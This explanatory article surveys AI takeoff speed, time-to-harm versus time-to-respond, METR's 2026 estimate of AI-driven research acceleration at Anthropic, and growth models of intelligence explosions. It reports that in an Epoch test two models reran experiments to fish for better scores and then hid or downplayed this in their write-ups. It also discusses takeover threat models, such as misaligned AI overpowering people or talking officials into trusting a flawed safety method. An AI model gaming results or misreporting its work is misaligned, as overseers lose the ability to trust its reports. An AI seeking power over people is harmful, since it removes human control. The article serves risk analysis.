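# AI takeoff speed and how quickly advanced AI could cause catastrophe

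## What is takeoff speed, and what must happen before a capability does harm?

Takeoff speed is how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People who study the risks of advanced AI care about it mainly because it affects how much time governments, companies and scientists would have to notice problems and correct them. They could do this if AI systems became dangerous over decades, but mostly couldn't if the change took weeks. The catastrophe they worry about is harm so large that nobody could undo it, such as the death of much of humanity or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

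Takeoff speed is different from timelines, which are estimates of when advanced AI will arrive. One person could expect AI to match humans in fifty years and far surpass them a week later, while another could expect it to match them next year but take thirty more years to far surpass them. The two are related, though. Tom Davidson, who studied takeoff for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, points out in his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) that, for a given difficulty of building human-level AI, a faster takeoff implies a later arrival, because earlier, weaker systems did less to speed up AI development.

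Writers also choose different start and end points for takeoff, so two people can give very different lengths for it even if they expect the same events. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. He called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. A slow takeoff gives people time to adapt. In a fast one, he wrote, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost", and everything depends on preparations already in place. Davidson's main measure starts much earlier, with AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends with AI that could readily automate all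 of them. "Readily" means that the necessary engineering and reorganising would pay for itself and take under a year.

### Speed, continuity and impact

Continuity is separate from speed. It describes whether abilities rise along a smooth, predictable curve or in sudden jumps. The French AI safety centre CeSIA, in its textbook chapter *Takeoff*, describes it as a measure of surprise. A smooth curve can still be very steep. An ability that doubles every month is about four thousand times greater after a year. Someone could in principle have predicted every point on that curve, but would still have only a month between one doubling and the next. Davidson makes the same argument in a shorter post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, where he writes that progress without any kinks can be steep enough for a very fast takeoff. Progress can also be slow but discontinuous,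 with long quiet stretches and an occasional unexpected breakthrough. Many people use "fast" and "discontinuous" interchangeably, which leads them to take evidence that AI improves smoothly as evidence that it will improve slowly.

Davidson also distinguished capability takeoff, which is how fast AI abilities grow, from impact takeoff, which is how fast their effects on the world grow. A fast capability takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but either can be fast while the other is slow. Abilities might grow quickly while regulation, safety concerns and shortages of physical equipment hold back their use for decades. Or rules might keep AI out of the economy almost entirely until a misaligned system, one pursuing goals its makers did not intend, suddenly takes power by force. Davidson thinks impact takeoff is probably more important and harder to forecast.

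Takeoff speed is also hard to measure. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed using world economic output, calling takeoff slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Whether a slow takeoff in this sense would be safer is a separate, long-running dispute. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objects that economic growth and catastrophe would each follow new AI abilities after some delay, and that nobody has given a good reason for the two delays to match. He imagines a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought, which makes it much too expensive to transform the economy, but is clever enough to outmanoeuvre the people who might restrain it. Economic growth would still look normal when it did so. This limited point seems right, and it means that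 economic statistics may be the wrong measure to watch for signs of danger.

### Good's argument and Bostrom's three forms

The argument for expecting a takeoff, rather than steady improvement forever, goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the mathematician I. J. Good (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Many later quotations drop that proviso.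 Good still wanted the machine built soon, and his paper opens with the claim that "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

The argument gives a reason to think the loop can exist, but it doesn't establish how fast the loop would run. One round might take a day or a decade, and each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* reserves Good's phrase for the case in which the loop makes progress very fast. In current usage, recursive self-improvement is AI doing a growing share of the work of building better AI, and an intelligence explosion is a period in which this compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Good's loop could begin only once a machine beat people at everything, but the modern version has no such threshold, since AI that does a tenth of the work already helps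 a little. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts that recursive self-improvement has no single starting moment, but still finds it useful to speak of a point where it has clearly begun in earnest, with humans less and less involved.

Estimates of how fast the loop runs use four terms. Generation time is how long one round lasts, from one AI system to the better one it helps build. Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they do with it. Effective compute, a common measure of AI progress, is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. In an example from Open Philanthropy's summary of Davidson's report, one calculation with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. Returns to software research are how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research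 effort doubles. If doubling all the effort ever spent makes software four times as efficient, efficiency has doubled twice, so the returns are two. When returns are above one, progress that feeds on itself accelerates, so the results of growth models of AI research depend largely on that number.

Bostrom distinguished three ways an intellect could be "far beyond human ability". A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. His example, as organism.earth quotes it, is a computer emulation of a brain running ten thousand times faster than the original, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The outside world would seem almost frozen to such a mind. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects working together, such as many copies of one AI system, and it improves when someone adds more of them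 or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, just as humans can do things that no other animal can.

*Superintelligence 5*, an online reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, compares the three forms to ways of being a better baker: baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes. It illustrates the difference between speed and numbers with an internet search. A person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once find it only a bit sooner than one would. Copies help most when the work can be divided, but they have to spend effort communicating, which a single fast mind avoids. Bostrom thought that any of the forms could eventually produce the others, so the differences between them matter most early on, when a system has only one of the advantages.

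### From capability to catastrophe

Several things must happen before an AI ability does serious harm. A laboratory has to build a system that has the ability, perhaps without knowing it. Someone then has to be able to use it, whether a customer, an employee, a thief with a copy of the model, or the AI itself if it is acting on its own goals. Most serious harm also takes preparation, which can mean getting money, materials, practice, or access to other people's computers. Then the attack or accident happens, the harm spreads from the first victims to many others, and the damage becomes irreversible. The time to harm runs from when the ability first exists to when the damage becomes irreversible.

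In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use a coarser scheme for AI's effects in general. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, then becomes part of widely used products, and later measurably changes economies or the balance of power between states. They observe that computer scientists usually forecast the beginning of this sequence and economists the end, so their forecasts can seem to contradict each other even when both are right. They add that dangerous capabilities can matter before wide deployment. For catastrophe, this last point is the most important. People usually expect new technology to change the world slowly because millions of people and firms have to adopt it, but an attacker with one stolen copy does not depend on wide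 adoption.

When the AI is itself the actor, some of the steps shrink, because nobody has to give it access to its own abilities. Davidson argues that human decisions about where to deploy AI limit its impact only until misaligned systems realise that they can overpower humanity and try to. From then on, he argues, the systems force their way around those decisions. If they succeed, they could gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. Kokotajlo thinks an AI may not need even that at first. If it can neutralise its opposition, time works in its favour from then on. To do that, it might only have to persuade officials that a defective safety method works and that the method's critics are paranoid, and the damage could come years later.

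The moment that matters most is therefore the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Kokotajlo describes it as the day people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He says this could be the day a system is deployed, the day it finishes training, or years before either, though the loss would probably be gradual rather than happen in a day. Mowshowitz distinguishes the point of no return from the moment when AIs are visibly in charge and the moment when everyone is dead. These moments need separate forecasts, and someone who plans around visible disaster may act too late to change the outcome.

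Responding to the danger also takes several steps. First, someone has to recognise what the evidence means and be believed. Then people have to decide what to do, often across companies or governments with different interests. Finally, they have to do it, whether that means repairing software, making a vaccine or shutting down a data centre. Together, these steps make up the time to respond. If that is longer than the time between the first visible sign of danger and the point of no return, even a well-designed response will arrive too late.

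Every number in this example is invented. A laboratory builds an AI model that can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs electricity grids. On day 60 a criminal group steals a copy. The group spends ten months mapping grids and planting hidden code, and by day 360 the code is in so many control systems that engineers could no longer remove it before the group triggered it. On day 400 the group triggers it, and failures spread from grid to grid, wrecking equipment that takes years to replace. The point of no return is day 360, 40 days before the group triggers the code. A response takes 180 days: 30 for someone to understand the problem, 60 for grid operators and governments to agree on a plan, and 90 to fix the software.

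Suppose the laboratory tests its model for this ability and announces the result on day 10. That leaves 350 days before the point of no return, so the response finishes with 170 days to spare. Now suppose nobody tests the model, and the first visible sign is a fragment of planted code an engineer finds on day 340. That leaves 20 days, so the response finishes 160 days too late. The model, the thieves and the time to harm are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the date of the first sign.

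Faster AI can also shrink this margin by making the point of no return come earlier. If the thieves' model cut their preparation from ten months to one, the point of no return would fall on day 90, and even the warning on day 10 would come 100 days too late. The subtraction is a simplification, because the point of no return depends partly on how well people can respond. A quicker way of repairing grid software would shorten the response and also delay the point of no return, since engineers could remove more planted code in the time they had.

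Three scenarios would shrink the margin. First, AI could speed up research, initially into AI itself and then across science. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, another Forethought paper, describes how this could compress decades of technological development into years or months, so that new dangers arrive while people are still dealing with the old ones. Second, AI could think much faster than people, and so plan and act in a fraction of the time, while committees would take as long to meet as they do now. Third, AI could become far more capable than any person and find routes to harm that nobody was watching, in which case the first visible sign might come after the point of no return.

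## How fast is AI improving now, and how much of the speed comes from AI itself?

AI already does some of the work of building better AI, but the companies where this happens publish little of the data needed to tell how much difference it makes. The closest outside look so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a California nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that they interviewed employees about fifteen times and went through internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of the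 Claude models.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff on the project judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a checkable answer. METR calls it highly uncertain and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

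The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number. METR estimates that this number has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes almost two years of its earlier progress in one year. The estimate depends heavily on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other choices gave results from 1.1, which is barely an acceleration, to 2.9.

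When METR included models from all developers, it got a lower figure, 1.4. It offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their recorded scores, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make competitors' scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

People also disagree about the shape of the rise. Released models alone could suggest a single jump with Mythos, Anthropic's most capable line of models, and the same pace of progress before and after it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that this view was defensible until METR published scores for unreleased models, which don't fit it. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, replotted the scores and found that a jump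 at Mythos still fits them well if progress afterwards is also 1.63 times as fast as before. On that reading, the acceleration is real but smaller, and part of the past year's gain came from a jump that may not repeat.

The benchmarks are also becoming less informative. METR notes that Anthropic's models increasingly score near the top of the scale, where a test can no longer separate a good model from a better one. Two weeks after the assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded from METR's own tests of public models that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

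METR's figure was higher than many people had expected. Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz, while Anthropic, six weeks earlier, had put it at 1.5 or more in a document accompanying its Opus 5.5 model. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the boost from AI as significant but short of a doubling. But Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

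Some acceleration at Anthropic seems well supported. A doubling is plausible, but the case for it depends partly on evidence outsiders can't see.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's overall pace has doubled, it would be running at roughly 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, and AI adds the other 0.8. Both Bot Mutiny and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, report that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. METR thinks factors other than AI probably accounted for more of the acceleration in late 2025, when the pace first picked up.

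METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself. Researchers at Anthropic told METR they had seen "signs of life", meaning hints that such contributions could come soon.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's text, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were uncertain how to put it together.

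The process had other problems. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety work and making models more capable. One METR team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. For these reasons, the 80% is better treated as an informed opinion than as a measurement, though it comes from people who saw more than anyone else outside the company.

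Progress may also have become easier for reasons unrelated to AI assistance. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, cites reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task and which brought rapid gains once developers began using it heavily. He also argues that if AI did not supply much extra research labour, Anthropic's staff must have got more progress out of each unit of effort than previously thought possible. Doubting AI's contribution therefore means raising one's estimate of the returns to software research, and high returns are one of the conditions for an intelligence explosion.

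### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers' labour by far more than a factor of two, because labour is only one of several inputs to that progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

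Cotra divides effective compute into training compute and software efficiency. Researchers improve only the software, so if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all the extra growth. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth per year. If the total doubles from two units to four and training compute still supplies one, software must supply three, so its progress has to triple. If software used to supply two thirds of the growth, its progress has to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates that software progress must speed up by a factor of about 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

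Her next assumption concerns how researchers make software better. They have ideas and write code, but they also have to run experiments to see which ideas work, and experiments use a lot of computing power. Cotra uses a simple formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas function, and gives the two inputs equal weight:

speed of software progress = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

In this formula, quadrupling labour with the same computers only doubles progress, because experiments slow the researchers down. Making software progress two to three times as fast through labour alone therefore requires a labour uplift of 4 to 9, the squares of those speedups.

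The answer is sensitive to each of these choices. The table starts from the upper end of Cotra's range and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | How much faster software must improve | Labour uplift this requires |
|---|---|---|
| None: overall pace doubles, software supplied half of earlier growth, equal weights | 3 times | 9 |
| Overall pace is 1.4 times the old one | 1.8 times | 3.2 |
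| Software supplied two thirds of earlier growth | 2.5 times | 6.3 |
| Labour has a weight of 0.55 and experiments 0.45 | 3 times | 7.4 |
| Labour has a weight of 0.3 and experiments 0.7 | 3 times | 39 |
| Experiment compute is also twice what its old trend would give | 3 times | 4.5 |

The 39 looks far too high. If experiments mattered that much more than labour, AI could hardly have doubled Anthropic's progress by helping its researchers, so either experiments matter less or something else contributed. Davidson similarly thinks METR's result rules out the strongest version of the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments will stop AI from speeding up research, though he still considers it plausible that the shortage will limit progress later.

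Cotra's last step raises her estimate of the uplift from a range of 4 to 9 to about 10. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so a company that improves its software faster also uses up the easy ideas faster. Before AI helped much, Anthropic kept pace by hiring people and adding computers. Hiring hasn't sped up to match the new rate of progress, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold that rate steady. Suppose several months of faster progress have made the next improvement take 20% more research effort. If labour alone has to make up the difference, the uplift must be multiplied by 1.2 squared, a 44% increase, which turns 4 to 9 into roughly 6 to 13. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the true percentage. Cotra calls her estimate of 10 very uncertain and says that substantially more or less is plausible.

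She does have some support for it, because Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from the company's internal models, but such reports are weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey in it provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and question framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. People can easily notice that a task went quickly and forget the time they spent correcting the result.

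A tenfold labour uplift is worth much more than ten times as many employees, because that many people would get in each other's way. Cotra compares it to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, thought even an earlier claim of a fourfold uplift at Anthropic was very unlikely to be true.

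The objection that matters most for takeoff is in the last row of the table. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers much more productive, Anthropic would have had strong reason to buy them more computers for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but experiments run on a separate share of the company's machines. Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's that gives labour a weight of 0.55. If labour and experiment compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain (on a logarithmic scale), and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. This fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI itself accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

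The argument depends on Anthropic having bought the extra computers, which its incentives suggest but don't prove. If it did, some of what looks like AI improving AI came from buying more chips. A feedback loop that needs more chips each time round can go only as fast as someone can make and install them, a limit that doesn't apply to software that improves itself on the same machines.

### What the developers report

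Anthropic and OpenAI publish their own measures, most of which count work done. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to. It adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a July entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone make an individual researcher somewhat more than twice as productive. His estimate is the natural logarithm of 8, which is slightly above 2.

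Other figures from Anthropic show rapid gains in coding ability. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. Its success rate on the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also gives each new model the same task of speeding up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview had raised the speedup to about 52 times.

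Speeding up one task this much speeds up the whole job by much less. Suppose a researcher spends half the week optimising code and AI makes that half 50 times faster. The other half takes as long as before, so the week's work now takes 51% of a week, and the researcher gets through it almost twice as fast. The researcher can use the saved time to do more optimising, but the extra is worth less than the original optimising, or it would already have been part of the week.

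OpenAI describes similar changes. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's researchers use the GPT-5.6 Sol model throughout development, from fixing training systems to running experiments, and that the amount of text the models generate per researcher more than doubled with that release. OpenAI also had Sol carry out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction. Sol thus helped build another model, but a weaker one, and making a small model good is easier than improving the best model.

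The Decoder also cites an Anthropic statement that people make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions in its research. METR found that AI can't yet contribute significantly to the most important parts of training by itself. The two claims are hard to reconcile unless the few decisions that people still make are the ones that matter most, and the percentage doesn't measure how much each decision mattered.

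### What AI can do without human researchers

AI does much worse in some tests that involve no human researchers. Owen and Bye (2026) describe one in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* The research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent, on their own, a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model got 3,000 hours of time on AI chips and no internet access. Epoch then compared the improvement with that achieved by Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique human researchers had recently published in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper.

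On a generous reading, Sol recovered 35% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying techniques it had already learned. But its method made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared results after similar amounts of time and excluded gains from rerunning experiments. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models exaggerated their results. When they stopped making progress, they kept rerunning nearly identical experiments so that chance would eventually produce a better score, and their working shows that they recognised the problem. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol's write-up left them out. A company that used such a researcher would have to pay someone to check all its work, which would reduce the time saved.

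Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably been trained on the human paper and showed signs of recalling it, but they still did not match its result. Astra came closest, with a partial, uncredited copy of the human technique. So the models had trouble both coming up with an idea and implementing it. However, this was one task built around one invention, and choosing a different paper could have noticeably raised or lowered the score.

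Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, got a similar result by a different method. They gave AI agents two research questions from human researchers' unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both of the resulting papers. The tests came from CRUX, a Princeton evaluation project whose members recorded their predictions before the agents started (*Evaluations and Measurement*, 2026). A polished but empty paper is less likely to get past judges who have worked on the same question, but those judges may also be hard on rivals to their own work, and two papers is a very small sample.

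The gap is less extreme in ordinary research work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning a research project, and graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to people. The best two models averaged 65% in October. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached about 82% by November, but that no model met the standard for an employee on any of the tasks.

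These failures are compatible with a large labour uplift. Suppose a project takes a researcher ten days, and AI can now do nine days' worth of it almost instantly. The remaining day consists of choosing the question and noticing that a result is an accident, which AI does badly. The researcher now finishes ten projects in the time that one used to take, an uplift of ten, even though the same AI working alone would finish none. Epoch and CRUX tested AI alone, while METR's index reflects what Anthropic's people, models and computers achieve together. Anthropic's staff also use unreleased models and far more computing power than an outside evaluator can afford.

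This also means that scores on solo tests could stay low and then rise sharply. In the example, an AI that learned to do half of the tenth day's work would double the uplift from ten to twenty but still fail the solo test.

In an August entry in METR's collection, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. These records don't depend on researchers' opinions of their own productivity, and benchmark tuning can't inflate them. But they would miss much of what METR was looking for, because Anthropic has no reason to publish its best training methods. The rate could also rise sharply without any acceleration in AI research. For example, a mathematician using a good AI model doesn't need chips for experiments, so the chip shortage that holds back Anthropic's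 researchers wouldn't slow their work on a proof.

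## If AI does AI research, how quickly could progress accelerate?

People at Anthropic still do the most important parts of the research, so METR's estimate of a doubled pace can't directly show what would happen if AI did all of it. Forecasters estimate this with a growth model from economics. In the model, better AI adds research labour, which speeds up progress, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

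### The standard growth model

The economist Charles Jones introduced the model in 1995 to describe how an economy's stock of ideas grows. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how later writers adapted it to AI. The central equation is:

dA/dt = k × L^a × A^(1−b)

Here A is software efficiency, meaning how much useful work the software gets out of a given amount of computing power, and dA/dt is how fast A is rising. L is research labour, and k is a constant. The exponent a accounts for crowding, since researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If a is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent b accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If b is 0.4, then once efficiency has doubled, its percentage growth rate is about a quarter lower with the same researchers.

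While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it, L depends on the software itself, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. So L = C × A, where C is the computing power available for research. Putting that into the first equation gives:

dA/dt = k × C^a × A^(1+a−b)

If we hold C fixed, to see what software could do alone, and divide both sides by A, the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(a−b). Each time efficiency doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(a−b), so the next doubling takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the last. If a is larger than b, the extra AI researchers more than make up for new ideas being harder to find, and each doubling takes less time than the one before.

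Suppose the first doubling takes three months. Five doublings make the software 32 times as efficient, and the time they take depends on a − b:

| a − b | First five doublings | Next five | Five after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11.6 months | 5.8 months | 2.9 months |
| 0 | 15 months | 15 months | 15 months |
| −0.2 | 20.2 months | 40.4 months | 80.7 months |

Ten doublings, about a thousandfold improvement, take less than a year and a half in the top row and just over five years in the bottom row. Progress starts at the same speed in both, and nobody can yet measure a and b well enough to rule out either scenario.

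The letter r causes confusion in this literature because it has two meanings. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use it for the returns to software research, a/b. Ord uses it for the whole exponent on A, 1+a−b. Both cross one when a equals b, but otherwise they differ. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, uses central values of 0.3 for a, labour's exponent, and 0.25 for b. These values make the ratio 1.2 and Ord's r 1.05, so software has to double twenty times before the pace of progress doubles. If Ord's r were 1.2, the pace would double after five doublings of software.

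Ord also points out that the model describes an explosion in research labour. It counts how many AI researchers the chips can run and leaves out any rise in their intelligence. AI could also work on raising that intelligence, so he sees the model as something of a lower bound.

### Why the length of each round matters

In the top row of the table, each block of five doublings takes half as long as the one before. Even infinitely many blocks would fit into about 23 months, so the equation predicts that efficiency becomes infinite before the end of the second year. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects this. He shows that the equation gives this result only because it leaves out generation time, the length of one round of the loop.

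The equation assumes that every gain feeds back into research immediately. In practice, each round of improvement means designing a change, testing it, often training a new model and then putting that model to work. If a round always takes at least a month, a year holds at most twelve rounds. Each adds a finite amount, so the total gain over the year is finite. Growth can still be faster than exponential, because each round can multiply efficiency by more than the last. But efficiency can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time per round shrinks towards zero.

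The length of each round also has to shrink quickly enough. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. If the rounds take a year, then a half, a third and a quarter of a year, continuing in that pattern, the total eventually passes any number of years. Ord proves that growth reaches infinity in a finite time exactly when the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total while the gains add up without limit. Adding one unit per round is therefore enough if the rounds shrink fast enough. If they don't, even multiplying by a larger factor each round isn't enough.

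The time one round of improvement takes depends on what is being improved. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. Improving the main stage of training takes months, and Ord estimates that developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips would take decades. The fastest rounds change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects their gains to run out soon if everything else stays the same.

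He therefore thinks generation time will probably reach a minimum. Progress would begin as exponential growth at the pace of human research, then accelerate as AI took over the work and the rounds got shorter. It would then settle into much faster exponential growth and finally level off as improvements ran out.

Ord notes that even if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would still bring a decade of progress. Anyone trying to keep up would have the same trouble whether or not progress was heading for infinity. He suggests requiring leading developers to report their generation times. That seems sensible, since a minimum generation time of two weeks would leave much less time to respond than one of six months, and the companies must already know how long their rounds take.

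### Is the feedback strong enough?

Whether progress accelerates at all depends on the returns to software research. Forethought's estimate of those returns relies heavily on judgement, because it starts with data on image-recognition software and adjusts the result five times.

| Consideration | Estimated returns |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
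| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run add more | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| New, larger hardware no longer opens up easy improvements | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

The final figure is slightly above one. It would be below one without the doubling in the second row, which is based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Forethought uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and estimates about a 60% chance that progress initially accelerates beyond the first boost from automation. Eth and Davidson had earlier made a similar comparison of software gains with growth in research effort, and concluded that the feedback is probably strong enough for progress to accelerate.

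In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine how much a better model adds to research in practice, rather than assuming that software twice as efficient is worth twice as many researchers. Software efficiency and total research effort (people and computers together) have both been roughly tripling each year, so they assume that permanently doubling effort eventually doubles efficiency. By their figures, doubling efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. The feedback loop between better AI and more research effort can sustain an acceleration only if those 4.5 points at least double research effort, which requires about 15% more effort per point.

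Cunningham and colleagues then compare this with what Anthropic's staff reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. Staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, which is less than the loop requires. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and even if it were right, total research effort would rise by less than labour productivity.

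The 9% is an average, though, and the answer depends on the gain from the most recent points. If AI gave no help over the first ten points and the whole fourfold gain came in the last six, the gain over those six would be 26% per point, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say the figure has probably been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

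The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam reaches a more sceptical conclusion using Cunningham and colleagues' model. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, while on their numbers it would need to be less than twice as strong. The model is the same, so the disagreement must be about its inputs. A productivity gain of 1.3 to 1.6 times, instead of four, would be enough to produce an estimate like Naam's.

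Naam also argues that AI research is harder than benchmarks make it look, and that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, so researchers may need better AI just to keep progress from slowing. This serious objection fits the history of industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more researchers. Naam wrote in September that there was no sign of acceleration, but METR's November assessment weakens that part of his case, at least for Anthropic. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

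More data would narrow the range but wouldn't settle the question. In Ord's more general models, a limited period of growth can't show whether the process will explode, because weak returns could later become strong, or the reverse. He still counts measured returns above one as some evidence for an explosion.

### Computing power and training time

AI researchers would have to share the chips that run experiments, so progress would speed up by less than the increase in research labour. Forethought imagines an AI company that can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies its labour by 900. In a simple formula that gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, the 30-fold increase in speed makes progress 5.5 times as fast. The 30-fold increase in numbers, after accounting for crowding, multiplies that by another 2.8,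 making progress about 15 times as fast overall.

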